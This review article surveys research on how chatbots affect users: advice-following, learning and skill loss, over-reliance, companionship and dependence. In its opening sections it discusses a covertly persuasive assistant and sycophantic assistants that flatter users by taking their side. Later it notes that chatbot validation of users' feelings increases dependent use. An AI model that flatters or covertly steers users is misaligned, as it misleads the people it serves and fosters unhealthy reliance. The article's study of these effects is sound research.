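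Users of the covert version rated it as more biased than the control group rated the ordinary assistant, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a familiar assistant can shift its users' politics through occasional subtle remarks. It is much less informative about flattery, which faces neither obstacle. A woman who asks about her marriage every week brings up the subject herself, and she is unlikely to complain of bias when the chatbot takes her side. A sycophantic assistant also doesn't have to argue against what people already believe, as the persuasive assistant did.

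### From intentions to conduct

Cheng's study did not check whether participants went on to apologise, but Maier and colleagues studied a decision involving real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided beforehand how much of the prize would go to a malaria charity if they won. On average, they pledged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, although participants trusted the chatbot far more than the human adviser and found it more convincing.

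The result doesn't prove that the chatbot had no effect. Based on the reported test statistic, the true difference between chatbot advice and no advice could be anything from about £10 less to £1 more. There was also little reason to expect the chatbot to change people's decisions, because it adapted to the person it was talking to, and advice that follows users' own inclinations will rarely change what they do. When the researchers asked it directly how to split the prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, it suggested £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers.

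A chatbot that tries to persuade people can change what they do with their money. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. The lack of an effect in the lottery is therefore probably due to what the chatbot was trying to do rather than a general weakness of typed conversation.

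People's intentions can also change without their behaviour changing. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a health care experiment, patients with access to a chatbot said they were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice, but they attended appointments, bought medicine and completed tests about as much as before. Similarly, a person who feels less like apologising after a flattering conversation may still apologise.

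The largest study of whether people follow personal advice from AI comes from the UK AI Security Institute. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, which suggests that many people say they followed the advice whatever the topic. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the figure from 73.6 to 77.7 percent.

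People were about as likely to report following advice when the stakes were high as when they were low. Luettgau and colleagues see this as a sign of poor calibration, since a bad suggestion about a job does more harm than one about a recipe. It would be over-reliance if the advice had been bad, but the researchers found very little bad advice, and following sound advice on an important matter is sensible. A filter removed harmful messages before anyone saw them, and without it fewer than one participant in a hundred would have received one.

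The personal advice didn't make people happier, however. Just after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who said they had followed the advice had improved more than those who hadn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed a tip about their hobby. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to act and to feel better.

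## Experiments on thinking, memory and skill

Even good advice can leave people less able to manage without it. Someone who lets an assistant plan every train journey will usually arrive on time but stops planning journeys herself. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, which means relying on an outside aid, such as a shopping list, instead of remembering, planning or reasoning unaided.

An experiment on offloading can measure how well people do with the aid, how well they do once they lose it, or whether their ability has changed permanently. Reports often confuse these results, even though one can improve while another gets worse. Suppose Nadia and Tom can each plan 60 out of 100 train journeys correctly. Nadia then uses an assistant for a month, while Tom works from the timetables.

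| Journeys planned correctly, out of 100 | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Before the month | 60 | 60 |
| During the month (Nadia has the assistant) | 95 | 70 |
| On the day Nadia loses the assistant | 52 | 75 |
| Three months later, both without help | 60 | 75 |

With the assistant, Nadia scores 25 points higher than Tom. On the day she loses it, she scores 23 points lower than he does, partly because she is out of practice. After planning a few trips on her own, she is still 15 points behind him but as good as she ever was, so she missed a chance to improve but didn't lose any skill. If she had scored 50 at the end, she would have lost some. Most experiments stop on the day people lose the assistant and compare people like Nadia only with people like Tom, so they can't show whether people lost skill or only missed a chance to improve.

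### Practising with the answers at hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known trial, in which nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, or with neither. The pupils came from about fifty classes at a Turkish high school and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

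The abstract of an earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compares pupils who practised with AI to pupils who practised without it. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher and those with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. When the pupils later worked without AI, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower, while the tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm. Because the 17 percent is a difference between two groups, it probably means that the chatbot group had learnt less than the pupils who practised without AI, not that they had forgotten mathematics they knew before.

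Adults who lose an assistant also do worse at first. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In two, people solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3, and in the other they answered questions about reading passages. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar and could type "answer?" to get the solution. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

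| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 26 percent of the control group and only 3 percent of the AI group. When the researchers repeated the experiment, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping also became small enough to be due to chance, though it was clear in the reading experiment. The evidence that people solved fewer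 problems is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. Skipping also carried no penalty, so people who had just been given eleven answers may have seen little point in working out the twelfth.

In the repeat, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Participants who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group, who had also worked alone. These participants must have been more able or more willing from the start, and the people who asked for answers were probably less so. The results therefore don't show that asking for hints protects people. The three easy problems that everyone solved beforehand were too crude a test to detect these initial differences.

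### A trial in which AI users learnt more

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students learned more when they had access to AI. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use AI, and about 70 percent of those did, most often to have a concept explained. Everyone then took a test without help. The students with access to AI scored 7.2 points higher than the others, whose average was 56 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays without AI.

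Neither result is conclusive. Students with access to AI broke the rules more often during the first test, which may account for about a fifth of their advantage. Nobody cheated in the second session, but if AI made no difference, a gap in test scores as large as the one found would still arise by chance about 7 times in 100. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies of AI and learning, and found a benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of how an ordinary chatbot affects learning.

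Two features of the Middlebury trial help explain why its students gained. They had a fixed time to study, so when the chatbot saved them time on writing, they spent more time reading and searching. The fraction solvers could use the saved time only to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils that fits this explanation. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other pupils did just as well in exams, and the losses were mostly among those who finished fastest. The Middlebury students also knew a test was coming and their pay depended on it, which gave them a reason to ask for explanations.

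People who ask an assistant to plan a trip or write a message rarely expect a test on it, and they usually want to finish sooner. That makes them more like the people who typed "answer?" than like the students in Middlebury, but most of them aren't trying to learn anything.

Experiments with people at work have equally mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who had used AI to learn an unfamiliar tool did much worse on a test without AI. Perhaps senior lawyers know enough to notice what is good about a draft.

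### Remembering one's own work

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at MIT, popularized the idea that chatbots weaken the mind. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on their heads recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG). The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the head are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them.

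Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which former ChatGPT users wrote without tools and people who had worked without tools wrote with ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity. The researchers called this harm "cognitive debt", which suggests that it builds up and that users will face the consequences later.

In a comment on the MIT paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people. They point out that the MIT team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they allowed for chance findings. The paper reports in one place that former ChatGPT users quoted their essays better than people who had switched to ChatGPT, and in another that they quoted them worse. The recordings show only where one group's connectivity was stronger than another's. Weaker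 connectivity may reflect a change of strategy or less motivation, so it doesn't prove damage.

The search engine group is an even bigger problem for the idea of cognitive debt, because its members could quote their essays as well as people who had used no tools. They should have done worse if every outside aid caused cognitive debt. A more mundane explanation for the quoting results is that people remember sentences they struggled to write. Someone who pastes a paragraph from a chatbot never wrote it, so her trouble quoting it may not reflect a poor memory.

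*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested memory over two days. Students did three short programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and the analysis covered 55 of them. The ChatGPT users did better on the tasks but recalled less immediately afterwards (41 percent, against 53 percent for the web search users). Two days later the ChatGPT users recalled 39 percent, and they had not forgotten significantly faster than the web search users, so they seem to have taken in less in the first place.

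In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults replied to a work email about a problem, some with an AI assistant. They then had to explain the cause of the problem without AI, as if their boss had asked. According to Contractor and Reyes, people with less education who had used the assistant kept part of the advantage it had given them. The assistant's draft apparently also explained the problem to them.

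### Accepting answers without scrutiny

People can get correct answers from a chatbot without learning from it, but the danger is greater when an answer is wrong and they don't check it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand over a particular task, such as a sum, but keep thinking about the problem.

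The experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 359 people worked on seven such puzzles, and two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

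People without the chatbot got 46 percent of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71 percent right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 32 percent when its answer was wrong. They opened the chat for about half of the puzzles, and they adopted 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them.

The chatbot caused fewer errors than that last figure suggests. Participants adopted the wrong answer on about 42 percent of the puzzles for which the chatbot had one (0.53 × 0.80), but they made only 14 points more errors than people without a chatbot. If those who opened the chat were about as good at the puzzles as everyone else, two thirds of those who adopted the wrong answer would have been wrong anyway. The puzzles are so hard for most people that copying a chatbot that is wrong half the time is a reasonable strategy. Averaged over both kinds of puzzle, people with such a chatbot got 51 percent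 right, against 46 percent for people without one.

Participants couldn't know that the researchers had tampered with the chatbot. Someone who has found ChatGPT good at puzzles has reason to follow it, and Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Experimenters also can't tell from the final answer alone whether a participant failed to check the chatbot's answer or checked it and still found it convincing.

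A later experiment with 450 people deals with some of these objections and is much better evidence of over-reliance than the first. Half of them received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learnt after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the half without money or feedback. But they still accepted 58 percent, although the feedback gave them a chance to notice that the chatbot was unreliable. With money and feedback, people got 64 percent of the puzzles right on their own and 63 percent with the chatbot, so copying no longer helped them on average.

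In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot were 77 percent confident on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it. People with access were no less confident when more of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Time pressure made everyone less accurate, but frequent users of the chatbot did far better than people working alone when its answers were right. Someone rushing to rebook a cancelled flight is in a similar position and may do well to follow a mostly reliable assistant without much thought.

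### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied people's willingness to admit ignorance, which protects them from bad answers. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

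Without AI, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions in the first experiment and 44 percent in the second. With AI available, they declined 6 and 3 percent. A later experiment measured confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale with AI available, while the rate of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. The effect was much the same when the AI's answer appeared without people asking for it, much as happens now in many web searches.

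Participants didn't know the advice was wrong, so following it could have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue otherwise. If a friend who has usually been right about films tells you a uniform was purple, you have some reason to believe it. The experiments do show that people gave a great deal of weight to fluent answers on a subject where chatbots are weak. Money again made them more careful. When they earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got more answers right, though they still rarely declined to answer. People in such experiments probably accept answers so easily in part because they don't care about colours in films.

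### Lasting change

No trial found so far has followed people for years. Liu and colleagues tested participants within minutes, Contractor and Reyes tested theirs after a week, and the MIT team followed very few people over four months. Hardly any of the tasks resemble what people ask a personal assistant to do, such as planning a holiday. It is therefore unknown whether years of such help weaken a person's ability to plan.

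The longest record covers schoolwork, and the study did not use random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares students' work on mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the data cover 3.2 million interactions with an online tutor over ten years. After the release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and later did worse on such problems in supervised tests. They did not speed up when supervised, which makes AI a likely cause. But students who started after 2022 had also missed much school during the pandemic, which may have harmed their work on word problems in particular.

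This too compares Nadia with Tom, because the later students never had the practice that the earlier ones did. Researchers usually illustrate the loss of an existing skill with a study of doctors who examined the colon with AI help and afterwards did worse without it. Shaw and Nave cite it as a sign of "deskilling". The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the decline.

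Older technologies offer only weak precedents. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported that people remembered trivia less well if they believed a computer had saved it. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce another result from the same paper, that hard questions make people think of computers. Later researchers reproduced the effect of saving, but only when participants had reason to trust that the computer would keep the file. A 2020 study found that drivers who used satellite navigation more had worse spatial memory and declined faster over three years. However, only 13 people took the follow-up test, and they had chosen for themselves how much to use satellite navigation.

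### When a lost skill is no loss

People have long used tools to do some of their thinking. Few now remember their friends' phone numbers or do long division on paper, and few regret it. Because people can hold only so much in mind at once, someone who no longer has to remember her appointments can pay more attention to the one she is at. Memory experiments support this. In 2015, Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found that people who had saved one list of words on a computer remembered the next list better. The Middlebury students likewise used the time that AI saved them to read more, and enjoyed the task more. On this view, if people will continue to have the assistant, their performance with it matters more than their performance without it.

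The argument is even stronger for adults who once had the skill. Nadia could relearn timetables in a weekend if she ever needed them. Meanwhile, if the assistant saves her 15 minutes per trip and she values her time at $30 an hour, the time saved is worth $7.50 per trip.

However, she may need the skill to check the assistant. Suppose it books an impossible connection on 2 percent of trips, and each error she doesn't catch costs her $400 for a new ticket. A practised planner sees at a glance that six minutes isn't enough to cross a large station, and catches nine in ten such errors. Someone out of practice catches five in ten. The lost skill costs her 0.02 × 400 × 0.4 = $3.20 per trip, less than the $7.50 she saves, so the defenders of offloading are right in this case. If the assistant made this error on 5 percent of trips, the lost skill would cost her $8 and she would do better to keep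 planning trips herself. As assistants become more reliable, fewer skills will be worth keeping just to check their work.

The calculation doesn't work for a child. Liu and colleagues point out that fractions are a prerequisite for algebra, so a pupil who skips them loses much more than the ability to add 5/6 and 1/3, and she has no earlier skill to recover. The calculation also doesn't work for tasks whose value depends partly on who does them, such as writing a condolence letter, which shows a friend that someone took the time to think about her. *PAUSE* describes an experiment in which AI drafting made email replies more polished and positive, but recipients who suspected AI trusted the sender less.

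People also can't easily tell in advance which skills they will miss. Deciding what they think about a difficult question is probably one worth keeping, and it is the skill they practise least when a chatbot gives them a finished opinion, for example on whether to apologise to a sister.

### Making people think first

An assistant could let people keep a skill by making them start each task without its help. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and had them decide a civic question and defend the decision in an essay. Each person had access to a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

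With 30 minutes, people who began without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had it from the start. Those who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when everyone had only ten minutes. Extra time helped them little, perhaps because they had already settled on an answer. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every condition, so users may not notice which arrangement works best for them.

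Someone with a weekend to choose a care home for her father should therefore probably read the brochures before asking a chatbot, while someone with ten minutes to choose a hotel should ask right away. A product that made everyone wait for an answer would help her but annoy the person choosing a hotel.

An AI tool can also leave part of the work to the user by giving hints. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool but steered a randomly chosen group towards doing more of the work themselves. The table shows how much better those groups did on later tests than the other learners.

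| What the researchers added | Effect on later test scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hints designed by teachers instead of answers | +0.18 |
| Written guidance on using the AI | +0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that guides the learner in steps | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, in another course | No gain in exam scores |

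Most of the effects are modest, and the one large result is so far from the others that the experiment needs repeating. In the last experiment, the guidance made students paste fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam results didn't improve, so making people use a chatbot less is evidently not enough. The Turkish tutor in the first row raised pupils' practice scores more than the ordinary chatbot did. But teachers had prepared its hints, and a personal assistant won't have hints like these when it helps someone plan a holiday.

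To reduce over-reliance on AI in decisions, designers have tried cognitive forcing functions, which make users commit to an answer before they see the AI's, wait for it, or ask for it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that these measures have worked, but mostly in tests with multiple-choice questions. Explanations help only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In the best-known experiment on forcing functions, published by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that trains its product on users' ratings would soon remove those designs.

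*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends adding friction only at critical decision points, which seems the best compromise. A 30-second pause that let the user catch one more error in ten would be worth the time before buying the 400-dollar ticket in the earlier example, but not before making a free restaurant booking.

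## Surveys of users and the measurement of dependence

Surveys can reach people who use a chatbot for their own reasons, while most of the experiments so far gave one to people who hadn't asked for it. Surveys can also estimate how many people use chatbots for their own reasons, though the estimate depends heavily on the question asked.

### How many people turn to chatbots for company

About half of American adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February. The table shows the percentage of adults who ever use a chatbot for each purpose. The figures by age come from Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), and those for all adults come from Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

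| Purpose | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54 | 53 | 37 | 20 | 42 |
| Work (employed adults only) | 41 | 43 | 29 | 18 | 38 |
| Fun or entertainment | 33 | 36 | 20 | 7 | 25 |
| Diet and fitness information | 30 | 25 | 14 | 7 | 20 |
| Medical advice | 27 | 25 | 17 | 11 | 20 |
| Emotional support or advice | 20 | 13 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Companionship | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

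Half of adults don't use chatbots. Among those who do, about one in five has sought emotional support and one in twelve has sought companionship. Pew's list doesn't include bookings or purchases, so it can't show how many people use a booking assistant.

Another Pew survey found that 12 percent of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice, 16 percent for casual conversation, and more than half for schoolwork, as Silberling reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, but Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 have used one or the other, including over a third of 9-year-olds. These figures include children who have used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT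 only once.

Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital conducted the widest international survey, questioning more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82 percent had used AI to look up information, 68 percent to get advice and 33 percent as a companion. About 20 percent of those in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with around 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of Australians but only 12 percent of Poles rated the relationship as high in quality.

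In South Korea, a recruitment site asked 1,110 young job-seekers whom they turn to first with a worry. Friends came first with 31 percent and generative AI second with 26 percent, ahead of family with 18 percent, according to the news site iNews24. Seventy percent had confided in an AI at some point. Job-seekers on one website aren't a national sample, and they may have more worries than most people.

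### Why the estimates differ

Pew found that 7 percent of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship, while Gallup found that 33 percent of young people had used AI as a companion. The surveys covered different ages and countries, but differences in wording probably also contributed to the gap. Gault's article also says that Gallup's 33 percent "had an AI companion", which sounds like a lasting relationship. Someone who chatted with ChatGPT on one dull evening could truthfully say that she had used it as a companion but didn't have one.

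Elon University, working with the *Washington Post*, asked a broader question. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) puts the share of online American adults with significant emotional or social uses for chatbots at 27 percent. iNews24 describes these uses as asking personal, emotional or social questions, which could include how to word a message to a landlord. Elon's sample may also have used chatbots more than Pew's did. In the same project, 65 percent of adults said they had used a large language model in the past week, whereas only about half of Pew's respondents used chatbots at all. Scaling 27 percent down from 65 to 50 gives about 21 percent, still twice Pew's figure for emotional support.

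Half of the people who used chatbots in this way told Elon that the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or upset. The general public is more pessimistic. In June 2026, Pew found that 39 percent of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who used them for loneliness, and 19 percent thought the opposite (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*, 2026). *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports that opinions differed by age and race. Few Americans have sought emotional support from a chatbot, so these answers mostly reflect the reputation of chatbots rather than experience with them.

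The effect of wording is clearest when researchers ask the same people in several ways. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) did this with 1,131 Character.AI users. When users had to choose one main reason for using the service, 11.8 percent chose companionship. When they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words, 51 percent used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Of the 237 users who donated their chats, 92.9 percent had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship.

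That last figure may be too high. The paper also reports that only 47.8 percent of those who hadn't chosen companionship had such a conversation. Both figures can be right only if most of the donors had chosen companionship, which seems unlikely because donors were no more likely to choose it than other users. Role-play also makes these conversations hard to classify, since a user who writes love scenes between a prince and a goblin may be enjoying a story rather than looking for a partner.

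### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues recruited American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. Half had been using it for over a year. The 237 people who donated their chats contributed 4,664 sessions. The team measured well-being by averaging each person's answers to six statements, rated on a scale from 1 to 7. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, the supplement to the journal version, lists the statements, which include "I am satisfied with my life" and the reverse-scored "I feel lonely".

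The main results are regression coefficients. Each one estimates the difference in an outcome between people who differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others in the model. The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the other numbers in its tables show that well-being stayed on its seven-point scale. The coefficient of −0.48 for companionship therefore means that people who chose it as their main use scored about half a point lower than other users of the same age, gender, relationship status, time on the service and intensity of use. The confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.70 points lower. Single people scored 0.47 points lower than people with a partner in the same model, which is about the same difference.

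Users with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were somewhat more likely to choose companionship. A network one standard deviation smaller was associated with a probability about three percentage points higher (a coefficient of −0.03), or roughly 15 percent instead of 12. People with smaller networks were also slightly more willing to disclose personal matters to chatbots, by a tenth of a standard deviation. Network size was much more strongly linked to well-being, at about half a point per standard deviation.

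The model behind the half-point difference doesn't adjust for network size. Another model adjusts for it but leaves out intensity of use. In that model, the difference between companionship users and others shrinks to 0.22 points, with a confidence interval that almost reaches zero. Some of the lower well-being therefore probably comes from having fewer people to talk to. The well-being questions also cover loneliness, support and belonging, so people with few friends were bound to score lower.

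The team also tested whether the difference in well-being between companionship users and others depended on how intensively people used chatbots and how freely they confided in them. The table gives this difference, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.09 | −0.40 | −0.71 |
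| Willingness to disclose | +0.10 | −0.28 | −0.66 |

Among companionship users, heavy and light users reported practically the same well-being (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01 points per standard deviation of intensity). The difference in the first row between companionship users and other users grew with intensity only because heavier users who came for other reasons reported higher well-being. Each extra standard deviation of disclosure, however, went with 0.30 points less well-being among companionship users.

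Both patterns are tentative, because only about 133 people chose companionship as their main use, and neither pattern was statistically significant when the team identified companionship from users' own descriptions. The donated chats suggest why people who disclose more might be worse off. Of the conversations with a lot of disclosure, 60.8 percent involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. People in such distress have more to confide and lower well-being, whether or not confiding in a chatbot harms them.

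In the Stanford study's published coefficients, people with small networks of confidants had lower well-being overall, but the heavy users among them were better off than the light users. Each extra standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.36 points more well-being for people with networks one standard deviation below average, and 0.14 points more for those one standard deviation above. The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), instead reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks.

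This doesn't show that heavy use is good for isolated people either. The intensity scale includes the statement "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots", and people who are proud of a hobby may be more cheerful anyway. In the donated chats, intensity had no clear link with well-being. Companionship also didn't appear to make up for a lack of friends, since the difference in well-being between people with small and large networks was about the same whether or not they used chatbots mainly for company.

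### Three explanations for one correlation

Talking to a chatbot could make people lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. Some of the Character.AI users believed this had happened to them, including one who no longer talked to their husband. But loneliness could equally lead people to chatbots, in which case those who use them for companionship would already have been unhappy when they signed up. Or something else could cause both. Someone who becomes too ill to go out has more time to use a chatbot and sees fewer friends, and would be lonelier even without the app.

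All three may be true of different people. Other users wrote that practising with characters had made them better at awkward conversations. A survey that averages their answers with those of people who withdrew from their friends can hide both effects. Gallup likewise found that young people with AI companions were lonelier, but it couldn't tell whether the loneliness or the companion came first. In its survey, young people who had no friendships of any kind often lacked a trusted adult outside the family. Lacking both could make a teenager lonelier and more willing to talk to a chatbot.

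Surveying the same people repeatedly at least shows what came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26 and 30 percent had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months. Social use included asking for advice on life decisions.

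Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways, with different results.

| | Lonelier people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more later became lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| One question about emotional isolation | Yes, according to Hedrih | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No clear effect |

The evidence that loneliness leads people to chatbots is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier, which rests on a single survey question. Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so it may respond too slowly to show a change within four months, or the single question may pick up passing moods. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

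Chatbot use that precedes social isolation may not have caused it. Suppose a man's depression deepens in spring, he starts talking to a chatbot in May, and by September his friends have stopped inviting him out. The depression could have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. Folk and Dunn did check for sudden events such as moving house or a breakup. A breakup tended to reduce social connection but not to increase chatbot use, so breakups are unlikely to explain the pattern.

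On average, people did not use chatbots more as the year went on, which suggests that loneliness and chatbot use do not strongly reinforce each other. The reinforcement may be weak, or it may affect only a few people, possibly including some who stopped answering the surveys. In most of the randomised trials, chatbots brought brief relief but left loneliness largely unchanged, which also suggests that any harm to the average user is small.

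### Asking people whether they are dependent

Researchers measure dependence with scales that ask people how far they agree with a list of statements. Many of these scales are based on the symptoms of drug addiction, or on earlier scales for phones, the internet and relationships. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scales match what young adults mean by dependence. They surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 in the summer of 2025, all of whom used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The table compares their median answers with those of the other 216.

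| Statement | Scale | Felt dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I become fully absorbed" when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| I always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I couldn't bear to lose access to chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| I am emotionally dependent on chatbots | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy, anxious or upset without them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |

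Even people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with these statements. Their accounts explain much of the mismatch. They meant that they turned to a chatbot first for almost everything, used it to save effort, or had handed over their learning and decisions to it. One felt the need to talk to a chatbot before making any decision, and another was getting better grades but learning less. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the group was mostly describing reliance on a capable tool, while several of the statements are about emotional dependence.

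The scales can still rank people reasonably well, because people who felt more dependent also tended to agree more with each statement in the table, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.50. But a researcher who counted only those above the midpoint would miss most of the people who feel dependent. This result may not apply to users of companion apps, who might agree with the emotional statements much more often.

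People who felt dependent on chatbots typically used one several times a day, while the others typically did so several times a week. The length of their sessions didn't clearly differ, so a reminder to take a break after a long session would miss many of the people who felt dependent. Of the 15 design features the researchers asked about, only a chatbot's validation of users' thoughts and feelings clearly separated the groups. People who felt dependent said it somewhat increased their use, which fits the experiments on flattery.

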